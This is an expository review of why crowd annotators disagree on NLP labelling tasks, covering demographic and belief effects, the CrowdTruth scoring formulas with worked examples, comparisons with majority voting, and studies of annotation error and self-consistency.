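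Annotators' knowledge is hard to measure by asking them whether they understand an item. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive English social media comments were, and let them answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. All the participants had reported good English, but the highest rates were surprisingly in regions with many native speakers. Women also gave the answer more often than men (5 per cent against 3). The figures may reflect willingness to admit confusion as much as understanding. Many projects discard such answers or don't offer the option, and annotators who don't understand an item then have to guess.

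### Beliefs and moral values

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for effects of belief as well as group membership. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their identity, politics and beliefs.

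The best predictor of how participants rated the prejudiced posts was their score on a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. Scores correlated at −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness and −0.57 with ratings of racism. Squared, these correlations mean that the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between participants in the first rating and a third in the second. Conservative politics correlated with the same ratings at −0.37 and −0.44. Race mattered less, since Black participants rated the offensiveness of these posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants at 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

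The strongest correlations are partly between two expressions of the same opinion. One post claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to what the scale of racist beliefs measures. Somebody who agrees with the post is unlikely to call it racist. This is still an effect of the annotator's background, but beliefs will probably predict labels less well when the item is about something else. For the posts in African American English, the same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism. Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to find these posts more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference.

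They also ran a study more like an ordinary annotation project, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings, but the coefficients were only −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the first averaged each person's ratings over five posts, while the second predicted single ratings and measured each belief with one question instead of a full scale. But datasets consist of single labels, so the second study is probably the better guide to how well beliefs predict them.

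*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) used the D3CODE ratings to study moral values, which participants reported in a questionnaire of 36 statements. On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region around China to 1.19 in Arab countries. Regional differences were smaller but still significant among the half of participants who received a definition of "extremely offensive language", so clearer guidelines would not have removed them.

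Two values helped to explain the differences between regions. They were Care, which means avoiding harm to others, and Purity, which means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. Davani and colleagues then divided each person's score into two parts:

Care_i = Care_c + Care_(i−c)

Care_i is the score of person i, Care_c is the average in that person's country, and Care_(i−c) is the person's distance from that average. People one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 for Purity. Davani and colleagues' estimate for a country's average Care score was larger (0.27), but it was not statistically significant and was very uncertain, as one would expect with only 21 countries. The study therefore shows that personal values matter within countries, but it does not rule out an effect of national values.

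### Why group averages predict individual labels poorly

Differences between countries accounted for 2.9 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between regions for another 0.7 per cent. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent, about eleven times as much as the two combined. Some of this variation presumably comes from habits, such as using the high end of the scale, rather than from values.

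The ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950, is the assumption that individuals behave like the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of earlier research in which white annotators were more likely, on average, to label African American English as toxic. This doesn't mean every white annotator is more likely to do so.

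A group difference can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting what one person will do. Researchers often express the size of such a difference as

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two groups and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group differ. For the offensiveness of the prejudiced posts, Sap and colleagues found a d of 0.30 between Black and white participants. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen Black participant gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58 per cent of the time. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time.

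Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States. Their basic model had a shared component that processed the comment and a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's other labels. A second model added components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same group components but with annotators assigned to groups at random.

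The real groups gave no significant advantage over the random ones. For women, for example, the models scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. The score is macro F1, which combines the accuracy on toxic and non-toxic labels and has a maximum of 100. But every model could already learn from the annotator's own labels, so the experiment shows only that group membership adds little to that information. Group membership could still help when a project has no other information about an annotator, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can serve as a starting point.

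The kind of task also matters. Orlikowski and colleagues report that in 2022, Laura Biester and colleagues compared annotators of different genders on four tasks and found no significant differences. Xu and Jurgens list word similarity, sentiment and NLI among the less social tasks where demographic traits do not consistently explain the labels. This suggests that the demographic effects found in research on toxic language may not apply to NLI, although annotators' knowledge or labelling habits could still affect NLI labels.

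### Modelling the text and the annotator together

Most of these studies concentrate on the annotators and pay little attention to the wording of the items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, modelled both in four datasets of harmful language, with more than 8,000 annotators and 205,000 labels in total. In simplified form, their model is

y_ij = α + text_i + traits_j + combinations_ij + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

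Here y_ij is annotator j's rating of item i, and α is the overall starting level. The next terms represent features of the text (such as the number of hateful words), traits of the annotator, and combinations of these. The item baseline u_i covers anything else that makes people rate an item high or low, and the annotator baseline v_j covers a person's tendency to give high or low ratings. The last term is the remaining error. Because there were hundreds of possible effects, the method pushed small and uncertain ones towards zero, and Maurer and colleagues counted only those that stayed clearly different from zero.

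| Dataset | Annotator traits with an effect of their own | Example of a combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | none | hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more |
| MHS (hate speech) | none | older conservatives rated lower than younger ones, and older liberals higher |
| D3CODE (offensiveness) | the moral value Care | women tended to rate comments with slurs about prostitution higher |
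| CTDP (toxicity) | being fine with seeing the comment; wanting it removed | wanting a comment removed had a different effect among people who use online forums |

The combined effects help explain why simple group averages work so badly. If older conservatives rate lower and older liberals rate higher, age may appear to have no effect in a sample that contains both. But the two CTDP traits hardly count as background, because wanting a comment removed is much the same judgment as calling it toxic.

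The results also vary a great deal between samples. When Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the D3CODE annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects appeared in both. One effect in MHS was probably an accident, because Hindu annotators happened to receive more comments with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters, and tended to rate them as not hateful.

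Maurer and colleagues also reanalysed group differences that an earlier study of POPQUORN had reported. When the model had a baseline for each item but none for each annotator, several differences by race and age were significant. None remained significant once the model included annotator baselines. The 13,036 ratings came from only 262 people, and the model without annotator baselines had treated each person's ratings as independent evidence about that person's group.

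The estimated differences hardly changed, however. Hispanic or Latino annotators rated comments 0.41 points lower than the comparison group in one model and 0.40 points lower in the other, but the standard error, which measures uncertainty, rose from 0.08 to 0.28. The true difference could now plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 points lower to 0.15 points higher. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that the groups rate alike. To find out, researchers would need more annotators from each group.

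## Can label counts alone show which corner is at fault?

CrowdTruth, the method that Aroyo, Welty and their colleagues built on the triangle, scores items, annotators and labels separately, using only the labels and a record of who chose them. In principle, a project could use these scores to diagnose its disagreements from data it already has. The scores show where disagreement is concentrated, but often not which corner is at fault, because the same votes can fit more than one cause. To trace disagreement to one corner, researchers have also rewritten sentences, changed instructions or given annotators questionnaires.

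### From labels to scores

The 2015 version records each annotator's answer to an item as a vector, a row of numbers with one place for each possible answer. In the medical task there are 14 places, for the twelve relations, "none" and "other". The row has a 1 for every answer the annotator chose and a 0 everywhere else. Adding up the rows for a sentence gives the sentence vector, which counts the votes for each answer.

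CrowdTruth compares two vectors x and y by their cosine:

cos(x, y) = Σ xₖyₖ / (√Σxₖ² × √Σyₖ²)

The cosine is 1 if the votes in both rows have the same proportions, and 0 if the rows have no answers in common. A relation's score on a sentence is the cosine between the sentence vector and a row with 1 for that relation and 0 for every other. This equals the relation's votes divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. The sentence's clarity is its highest relation score.

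Aroyo and Welty print the counts for 20 sentences. Sentence 735 has 13 votes for "symptom" and none for anything else, so its clarity is 13/√169 = 1. Sentence 736 has 2 votes for "cause", 2 for "symptom", 1 for "associated with", 3 for "none" and 4 for "other". Its clarity should be

4 / √(2² + 2² + 1² + 3² + 4²) = 4/√34 ≈ 0.69

The article gives 0.61, so either that figure or one of the printed counts must be wrong.

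Clarity scores can look high even when annotators are divided. An even split between two relations gives a clarity of 0.71, and the stadium item from MNLI, which split three votes to two, would score 0.83. The highest score for sentence 736 is for "other", which suggests that its low clarity may be due to the label set as much as to the wording.

Annotators receive two main scores. One is the average cosine between an annotator's row and everyone else's votes on the same sentence. The other is the annotator's average pairwise agreement with the other annotators. Aroyo and Welty remove the least clear sentences before calculating these scores, so that annotators aren't penalized for receiving a batch of unclear sentences. Inel and colleagues also count how many labels each annotator chooses per item, because someone who chooses nearly every label will overlap with everyone.

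One relation's similarity to another is the probability that a sentence labelled with the first is also labelled with the second. A relation's ambiguity is its highest similarity to any other relation, and its clarity is the highest score it reaches on any sentence. In the 20 printed sentences, "location" has a clarity of 0.93 and "manifestation" only 0.43. This fits Aroyo and Welty's trouble finding "manifestation" in medical texts. But a perfectly clear relation would also score badly if none of the 20 sentences happened to express it.

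### Letting the scores correct each other

A simple cosine can be unfair to annotators who label difficult items. If ten people split evenly between two relations, each agrees with four others and disagrees with five, so each has a cosine of only 4/√41, or 0.62, even though both answers are popular. *Measuring Crowd Truth* (Soberón, Aroyo and colleagues, 2013) therefore subtracts the cosine from the sentence's clarity. In this example the difference is just 0.08, which counts as very little disagreement.

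Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, applied the same idea to the whole triangle. They argue that ambiguity in one corner spreads to the others, so each kind of score should take the other two into account. In their version, every item u has a quality Uᵤ, every annotator i a quality Wᵢ and every label a a quality Lₐ, all between 0 and 1. The cosine now gives more weight to better labels:

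c(x, y) = Σ Lₐxₐyₐ / √(Σ Lₐxₐ² × Σ Lₐyₐ²)

An item's quality is the average agreement between pairs of its annotators, with better annotators counting more:

Uᵤ = Σ WᵢWⱼ c(i, j, u) / Σ WᵢWⱼ

Here c(i, j, u) is the weighted cosine between the answers of annotators i and j to item u. An annotator's quality is the product of two averages, one for agreement with individuals and one for agreement with the rest of the group:

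Wᵢ = [Σ WⱼUᵤ c(i, j, u) / Σ WⱼUᵤ] × [Σ Uᵤ c(i, rest, u) / Σ Uᵤ]

A label's quality depends on Pₐ(i | j), the probability that annotator i chose label a on an item for which annotator j chose it. Clearer items count more in this probability, and better annotators count more in the average:

Lₐ = Σ WᵢWⱼ Pₐ(i | j) / Σ WᵢWⱼ

Because each formula needs the results of the others, all the scores start at 1, and the program recalculates them until they hardly change.

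In an invented case, three annotators each label two items as either "cause" or "side effect". Ana, Ben and Cal all label item 1 "cause". Ana and Ben label item 2 "side effect", but Cal labels it "cause".

In the first round, all the weights are 1. Every pair of annotators agrees on item 1, so its quality stays at 1. One pair in three agrees on item 2, so its quality is 0.33. An annotator's quality is their average agreement with each of the others multiplied by their average cosine with the rest of the group. Cal matches the other two on one of the two items, so both averages are 0.5 and Cal's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ana agrees with the others in three of four comparisons, an average of 0.75. Her cosine is 1 on item 1 and 0.71 on item 2, an average of 0.85, so her quality is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64. Ben's is the same.

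The second round uses these results as weights. Item 2 now counts only a third as much as item 1, so Cal's averages rise to 1/(1 + 0.33) = 0.75 and Cal's quality to 0.56. Meanwhile, Cal's low score from the first round makes the disagreement on item 2 count for less, and the item's quality rises too. The scores overshoot and then settle:

| Score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Stable value |
|---|---|---|---|
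| Item 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Item 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Ana and Ben | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Cal | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| "Cause" | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| "Side effect" | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

(Cal never chose "side effect", so the probability that others chose it when Cal did is undefined, and the calculation leaves it out.)

The final score for each label on an item is the label's share of the votes, weighted by annotator quality. For item 2, "side effect" gets 0.77 instead of the 0.67 that a simple count would give.

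Cal may have clicked without reading, or may have noticed a second meaning in item 2. The labels "cause" and "side effect" may also overlap, so that both answers are right. The votes and every number in the table would be the same in all three cases. The method divides the disagreement between the item, the label and Cal without any evidence about which of them caused it.

Dumitrache and colleagues reply that the mutual weighting limits misplaced blame. This works if an annotator disagrees only occasionally. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal labelled eight more items and all chose "cause" each time. Cal's score would then be 0.81 after the first round and 0.93 once the scores stabilised, close to 0.97 for Ana and Ben. Most of the blame would fall on item 2, at 0.34, and on "side effect", at 0.51. But "side effect" appears only on item 2, so the counts still wouldn't show whether the item or the label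 was at fault.

The weighting helps much less if the disagreement is systematic. If Cal disagreed on 50 items out of 100 in the same way, Cal's stable score would be 0.47, the same as with one item out of two. More data would not change the score, even if Cal were the only one of the three with medical training.

### How many annotators do the scores need?

Aroyo and Welty report that in several experiments, 15 to 20 annotators per sentence produced the same relative distribution of labels as larger groups of up to 50. In one of these, with 30 sentences and 16 relations, 10, 20 and then 30 people labelled each sentence. The overall distribution was the same with 20 and 30 people but different with 10. In further experiments, the lowest number that gave a stable distribution was 15. They add that this number very likely depends on the domain, though they had not investigated this deeply.

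In the published example, the distribution covers all 30 sentences together, and it can be stable even if the results for individual sentences are not. If a sentence divides people evenly, the share of votes for one label will typically vary by about 11 percentage points from one group of 20 annotators to the next. Twenty annotators may therefore be enough to show which relations people use in general, but the clarity of any one sentence remains rather uncertain.

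Fewer annotators may be enough if the aim is only to find the correct labels. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, accuracy stopped improving at about 8 annotators per item for medical relations, 5 for tweets and 10 for events in the news. For descriptions of sounds, it was still rising at 10, the most the researchers had for that task.

### CrowdTruth against majority vote

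Those figures come from the main comparison between CrowdTruth and majority voting. Two of its tasks were closed, meaning annotators chose from a fixed list. They picked medical relations in one and matched tweets to eight news events in the other. In the other two tasks, which were open-ended, annotators highlighted the words in a news sentence that referred to an event, or typed keywords to describe a sound.

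CrowdTruth accepted every label whose score on an item passed a threshold. Majority vote accepted labels that at least half the annotators had chosen or, if there were none, the most popular ones. The researchers measured both by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the method accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

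| Task | Items | Annotators per item | CrowdTruth threshold | CrowdTruth F1 | Majority vote F1 | Expert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 975 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Tweets | 3,019 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.955 | 0.932 | none |
| News events | 200 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 |
| Sounds | 284 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.843 | 0.258 | 0.450 |

CrowdTruth was better on all four tasks, and by a very large margin on the open-ended ones. An example in the paper helps explain why. Ten people describe a sound with the keywords "animal" (5 votes), "dog barking" (3), "walking" (2), "echo" (1) and "loud" (1). Majority vote keeps only "animal", while CrowdTruth with a threshold of 0.1 keeps all five keywords.

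A lower voting threshold would have done the same as the CrowdTruth score. Within an item, that score is the number of votes divided by a constant, so it ranks the labels in the same order as the votes do. Much of CrowdTruth's advantage on open-ended tasks therefore probably comes from accepting labels that few people chose, which majority voting could not do because its threshold was fixed at one half. An anonymous reviewer of *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* objected that the comparison penalised majority voting "by design", and pointed out that the researchers had found the best CrowdTruth thresholds by checking the results against the correct answers, which an ordinary project doesn't have.

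The correct answers are also open to question. When the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the paper's authors decided who was right. For sounds, this process accepted every label from annotators who had passed the quality checks, so a method that kept more labels could only do better. At the reviewer's request, the researchers added a second comparison that relied on the experts alone. CrowdTruth was still ahead on the open-ended tasks, but on medical relations it was essentially level with majority vote. The researchers replied that the expert labels contain errors and are sometimes incomplete.

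The comparison supports keeping minority answers when an item can have several correct labels. It provides little evidence about the mutual weighting, because it used an earlier version of the scores without that weighting.

McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan tested the 2018 version of CrowdTruth on simulated annotators in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021). They varied the number of annotators, labels and items, and compared the methods ten times in each setting. When the annotators were fairly unreliable, CrowdTruth significantly beat majority vote in 55 of 420 settings (13 per cent). With more reliable annotators, it did so in 3 of 70. With only three unreliable annotators, the two methods always gave identical results.

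That is a modest benefit, but the simulation left out the ambiguous items and overlapping labels that CrowdTruth is meant to handle. Every item had one correct label, and annotators made their mistakes at random. The results mainly show that the weighting rarely matters when annotator error is the only source of disagreement.

### Does a low annotator score mean a bad annotator?

Soberón and colleagues expected that annotators with an unusual but sincere opinion would find others who shared it, whereas careless ones would agree with nobody. Inel and colleagues call such groups "communities of thought". But the score averages an annotator's agreement with everyone, which can hide a small group. If ten annotators choose between two labels and the same three disagree with the other seven on every item, each of the three agrees with only two of the other nine annotators, an average of 0.22. Somebody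 who clicked at random would average about 0.5, higher than the three annotators who agree with each other perfectly.

Disagreement scores have a mixed record even at finding careless annotators. Soberón and colleagues checked the annotators by hand in two sets of 90 medical sentences. In the first set, the scores could identify all 12 of the bad annotators among 110. In the second, they found only half of the 20 bad annotators among 93. Their best accuracy there was 89 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for trusting everybody. Accuracy reached 95 per cent only when the researchers also looked at the annotators' written justifications, some of which were random text or the same phrase every time.

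*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2018 annotator score on tasks where people can legitimately disagree. In one dataset, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset's makers had identified 19 of these raters as spammers (people who answer without making a genuine effort). The other dataset was a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring annotators, a few more at each step, and checked who was left.

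On the chatbot data, CrowdTruth and random removal both soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, none of the tested methods ever did better than removing nobody. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of answers more than the other methods, because it tended to remove people who disagreed rather than people who were cheating.

Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out usually repeated the same answer, and someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers, CrowdTruth detected those who answered at random fairly well but failed to detect those who always gave the most common answer.

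These results come from only two datasets, because the researchers could find no others that still included known spammers, and the identification of the spammers may contain mistakes. In the comparison with majority vote, CrowdTruth's developers didn't rely on one score alone. They flagged annotators whose agreement scores were more than one standard deviation from the average, then checked a sample by hand. The check was necessary because, if scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of annotators will be that far below average on any one score, even if everybody is careful.

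Information about the annotators can help to separate minority views from bad work. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates the right label separately for different groups of annotators. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, and were equally accurate for majority and minority groups. According to the paper, models without such groups can make good annotators look bad when the disagreement is systematic. But a project has to know which group each annotator belongs to, and label counts don't include this information.

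### What a low label score leaves open

The label scores have had the least testing. Soberón and colleagues did not have enough data to judge them because some relations were much more common than others. The comparison with majority vote did not use the label scores.

In open-ended tasks, each item has its own set of answers, so researchers cannot measure how consistently people use a label across items. Dumitrache and colleagues therefore set the quality of every label to 1. This assumes that the labels are never at fault, so the method can attribute disagreement only to the item or the annotators. In the sound task, one person heard a balloon popping and another heard a gunshot, and it is reasonable to attribute their disagreement to the item. But people who use different words for the same thing, such as "loud" and "noisy", also appear to disagree unless the researchers merge the words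 first. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* merged words using spelling correction and a program that groups words of similar meaning, so the scores depend partly on how well that program works.

In closed tasks, a low label score can have several causes. According to Inel and colleagues, low clarity may mean that the label is an unattainable target for a language system or that its definition is faulty. Similarly, people may confuse two labels because the concepts are close, writers express them the same way, or the definitions are vague.

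These two problems need different remedies. A short definition was enough for "diagnose" but not for "cause" and "side effect". Both problems would lower the label scores in the first round, so Aroyo and Welty could tell them apart only after they had changed the instructions and collected new labels.

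## What do explanations and repeated labels add?

In 2025, Jayaweera and Dorr wrote that there was no established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguous content from disagreement caused by the guidelines or the annotators. CrowdTruth's scores can't separate them because different causes can produce the same votes. Some researchers therefore also ask annotators to explain their labels, or to answer again weeks later. This helps a good deal in identifying errors and annotators' lasting habits, but much less in identifying disagreement caused by the guidelines.

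### Why disagreement detectors don't find the cause

A disagreement detector is a program that predicts from the text alone whether annotators will disagree about an item. Jiang and de Marneffe built two in 2022, partly so that a project could spend its budget on extra labels for the items that need them. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI items with either clear agreement or clear disagreement. One detector gave each item one of the three NLI labels or a fourth, "Complicated", and the other could give an item several NLI labels at once.

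The first version had an F1 score of 62 for "Complicated", compared with 68 to 76 for the other labels. In its best run, it flagged 492 of the 771 contested items, along with 321 items that people had agreed on. The second version had an F1 score of 82 when each label was scored separately, but it chose exactly the right labels for only 46 per cent of the items with two labels. Current models would probably do better.

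Even with a perfect score, the program would not identify why annotators disagreed. The second version predicted "entailment or neutral" for 36 per cent of the items with probabilistic enrichment, such as Sir James's nod, and for 44 per cent of those with a small addition to the premise. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the first kind of disagreement to the input and the second to the annotators, but the program's output is the same for both.

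Jayaweera and Dorr make a similar objection to a 2025 detector by Park and Kim, which uses a language model's internal activity. The detector was trained on a mix of disagreements from all three sources, so it learns to detect disagreement in general. The 2026 method of Lee and colleagues detects ambiguity specifically, but annotators don't always disagree about ambiguous items.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

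In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation error from legitimate variation by asking annotators to review their own work. Four people (master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could choose several labels per item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the pairs, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

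In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum. A third chose contradiction and wrote, "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The fourth chose entailment and wrote, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round, the annotators who had chosen contradiction and entailment rejected their own reasons, which left neutral as the only label.

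Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who chose it for that item later rejected their own reason. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15 per cent) were errors, counting each label once per item. The rate was 25 per cent for contradiction, 20 per cent for entailment and 6 per cent for neutral. They also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. That figure must use a looser definition, since 129 labels can't account for errors in 188 items. It probably includes every item on which an annotator rejected one of their own reasons.

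Most of the variation remained after the review. Items had an average of 1.76 labels before it and 1.50 after. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 when only labels supported by at least two of the other three annotators were counted. The last increase is partly automatic, because removing labels that other annotators reject is bound to improve agreement.

An annotator's second opinion isn't always better than the first. In the preprint item, two other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction, even though the annotator who wrote it did not. People may also have changed their minds because they had just read three other views, or defended a mistake because they recognised their own sentence. The 15 per cent is therefore an estimate of how often people withdraw a label on reflection, in a sample of items that had already divided MNLI's annotators.

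Annotators' explanations sometimes indicate which corner of the triangle a disagreement comes from. In one premise, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. An annotator who chose both entailment and neutral explained that Tommy might have hurt "another guy". The pronoun is ambiguous, so the problem is in the input. In another item, students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted. One annotator chose contradiction because "Savor means to understand. Not to enjoy." The problem here is a gap in the annotator's vocabulary, and the annotator later withdrew the reason. The labels alone would not have revealed either cause.

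Other reasons are harder to trace to a cause. One premise says that an avenue "extends less than three blocks to the sea", and the hypothesis is that the sea isn't even three blocks away. An annotator labeled this pair neutral, explaining that we don't know where the narrator is. The cause could be an ambiguity in the text, a missing rule about assuming the same location, or an unusually strict reader. In VariErr's second round, annotators judge whether a reason makes sense, but they aren't asked to choose between these causes.

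### Can anything cheaper find the errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether programs and simple vote counts could find the errors without the second round. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 15 |
| Fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from VariErr's four annotators | 42 |
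| GPT-4, given the reasons | 46 |
| Least approval from the other annotators | 47 |

Unpopular labels are more likely to be errors, but even the best of these methods was wrong more often than right. Of the 100 labels that ChaosNLI's workers chose least often, at least one VariErr annotator still defended 65 after reconsidering them. Deleting rare labels to clean a dataset would therefore remove more considered opinions than mistakes.

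GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might well do better than the human annotators at this. *EVADE* (2025) has Llama and Qwen models generate the explanations as well as validate them, using the same 500 items. This would make the procedure much cheaper, but a model's explanation only shows how somebody could defend a label. The annotator may have chosen that label for another reason or by accident.

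### Asking the same people twice

Few projects check whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 NLP papers and found only 56 that reported checking this. They then ran their own test, taking 50 items from each of four datasets and choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Sixteen crowd workers labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart.

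| Task | Two people agree (%) | One person gives the same answer twice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | 58.6 | 72.6 |
| Offensive language | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Sentiment | 63.6 | 69.2 |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| All four | 66.7 | 74.2 |

Annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Even the most consistent one changed 18.5 per cent of their answers, so a few careless workers don't explain the inconsistency.

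If the workers had no lasting differences, one person's two answers would match no more often than the answers of two different people. For NLI, two people gave different answers 41 per cent of the time, and one person answering twice gave different answers 27 per cent of the time. So about two thirds of the disagreement between people could have arisen without lasting differences between them, and lasting differences account for the other 14 percentage points. This is a rough calculation from a small sample of difficult items. If some workers remembered their first answers, the 27 per cent figure understates how unstable their judgments were.

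Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to explain why annotators disagree about an item. If annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators did poor work. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to either kind of agreement.

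The test may have failed because of the experts, whose agreement on these labels ranged from a kappa of 0.47 for NLI to 0.02 for the reference task. But the idea also has a weakness, because a stable judgment can come from any corner of the triangle. An annotator may notice only one reading of an ambiguous sentence and choose the same label every time, or find a joke offensive one day and harmless another. Repeated labels are still useful for showing whether a judgment is stable.

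Researchers can also look for momentary lapses by following a project over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes political texts in Setswana that annotators labelled in batches. In every batch, the annotators confused "negative" and "neutral" most often, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism in the texts. In batches five to seven, confusion rose between all pairs of labels, as one would expect if the annotators had begun to label without paying attention. Repeating some items would help confirm that their attention had lapsed, since the later batches might simply have been harder.

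### A model with four sources of variation

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, much as psychologists treat an answer on a personality test. In simplified form, the answer of annotator i to item j on occasion t depends on

(μ_j + δ_ij) + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the meaning of the item that annotators share, and δ_ij is annotator i's personal interpretation of it. β_j is the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ_ijt is momentary noise. In the paper's examples, an annotator without medical knowledge labels a claim about vitamin D twice and misjudges it both times, which is a stable tendency. The same annotator judges a claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly once, which is noise. Two people who consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive have different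 personal interpretations.

Chew and colleagues applied this to VariErr with two definitions of error. Under the first, an annotator was wrong if their label differed from the consensus, which was the label whose reasons received the most approval. Under the second, they were wrong if they later rejected their own reason. A third analysis estimated how likely each judge was to approve each annotator's reasons. The table shows how much each source varied.

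| Source of variation | Errors against the consensus | Errors by the annotator's own later judgment | Approval of everyone's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.94 |
| Annotators who gave the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Annotators as judges | – | – | 1.16 |
| Pairs of annotator and judge | – | – | 0.23 |
| "Trials" | 0.05 | – | – |

These variances are on the log-odds scale, but they are easier to understand as error rates. Judged against the consensus, a typical annotator was wrong on a typical item about 18 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 32 per cent for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23 per cent for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. By the second definition, a typical annotator rejected about 7 per cent of their own reasons, and one who was a standard deviation above average rejected 21 per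 cent.

Whether disagreement seems to come from the items or the annotators therefore depends on what counts as a mistake. Most of the variation remains unexplained in both analyses. A logistic model like this one assumes a residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. With that residual included, items account for about 14 per cent of the total variance in the first analysis, and annotators for 30 per cent in the second.

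Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a single shared truth does, but their third analysis only weakly supports this. They had proposed that, if truths were individual, annotators and annotator-judge pairs would account for much more variation than items. Those two sources add up to 0.25, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest source was the judges, some of whom approved reasons much more readily than others.

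Differences in how strictly the annotators judged could also explain the 1.41. The group found the annotators' reasons about equally acceptable, with a variance of just 0.02 between the people who wrote them. The annotators differed mainly in strictness, and in the second analysis each person judged their own work. The four may therefore have been about equally good at NLI, while some judged themselves more strictly a month later. The variation between pairs is also ambiguous, because the 16 pairs include the four in which people judged themselves. A general tendency to approve of one's own reasons would produce some of that variation.

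### How far can one dataset support the model?

Chew and colleagues say that all four of their components appear in the data, but the evidence for momentary noise is very weak. Nobody in VariErr labelled an item twice from scratch. The two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label. The first scores it as an error if it differs from the consensus. The second also considers whether the annotator still accepted the reason for the label. Oddly, an annotator who chose the wrong label and then rejected the reason for it is scored as having made no error. The variance of 0.05 measures the difference between these scoring rules. Abercrombie and colleagues' two rounds of labels are much better evidence of noise.

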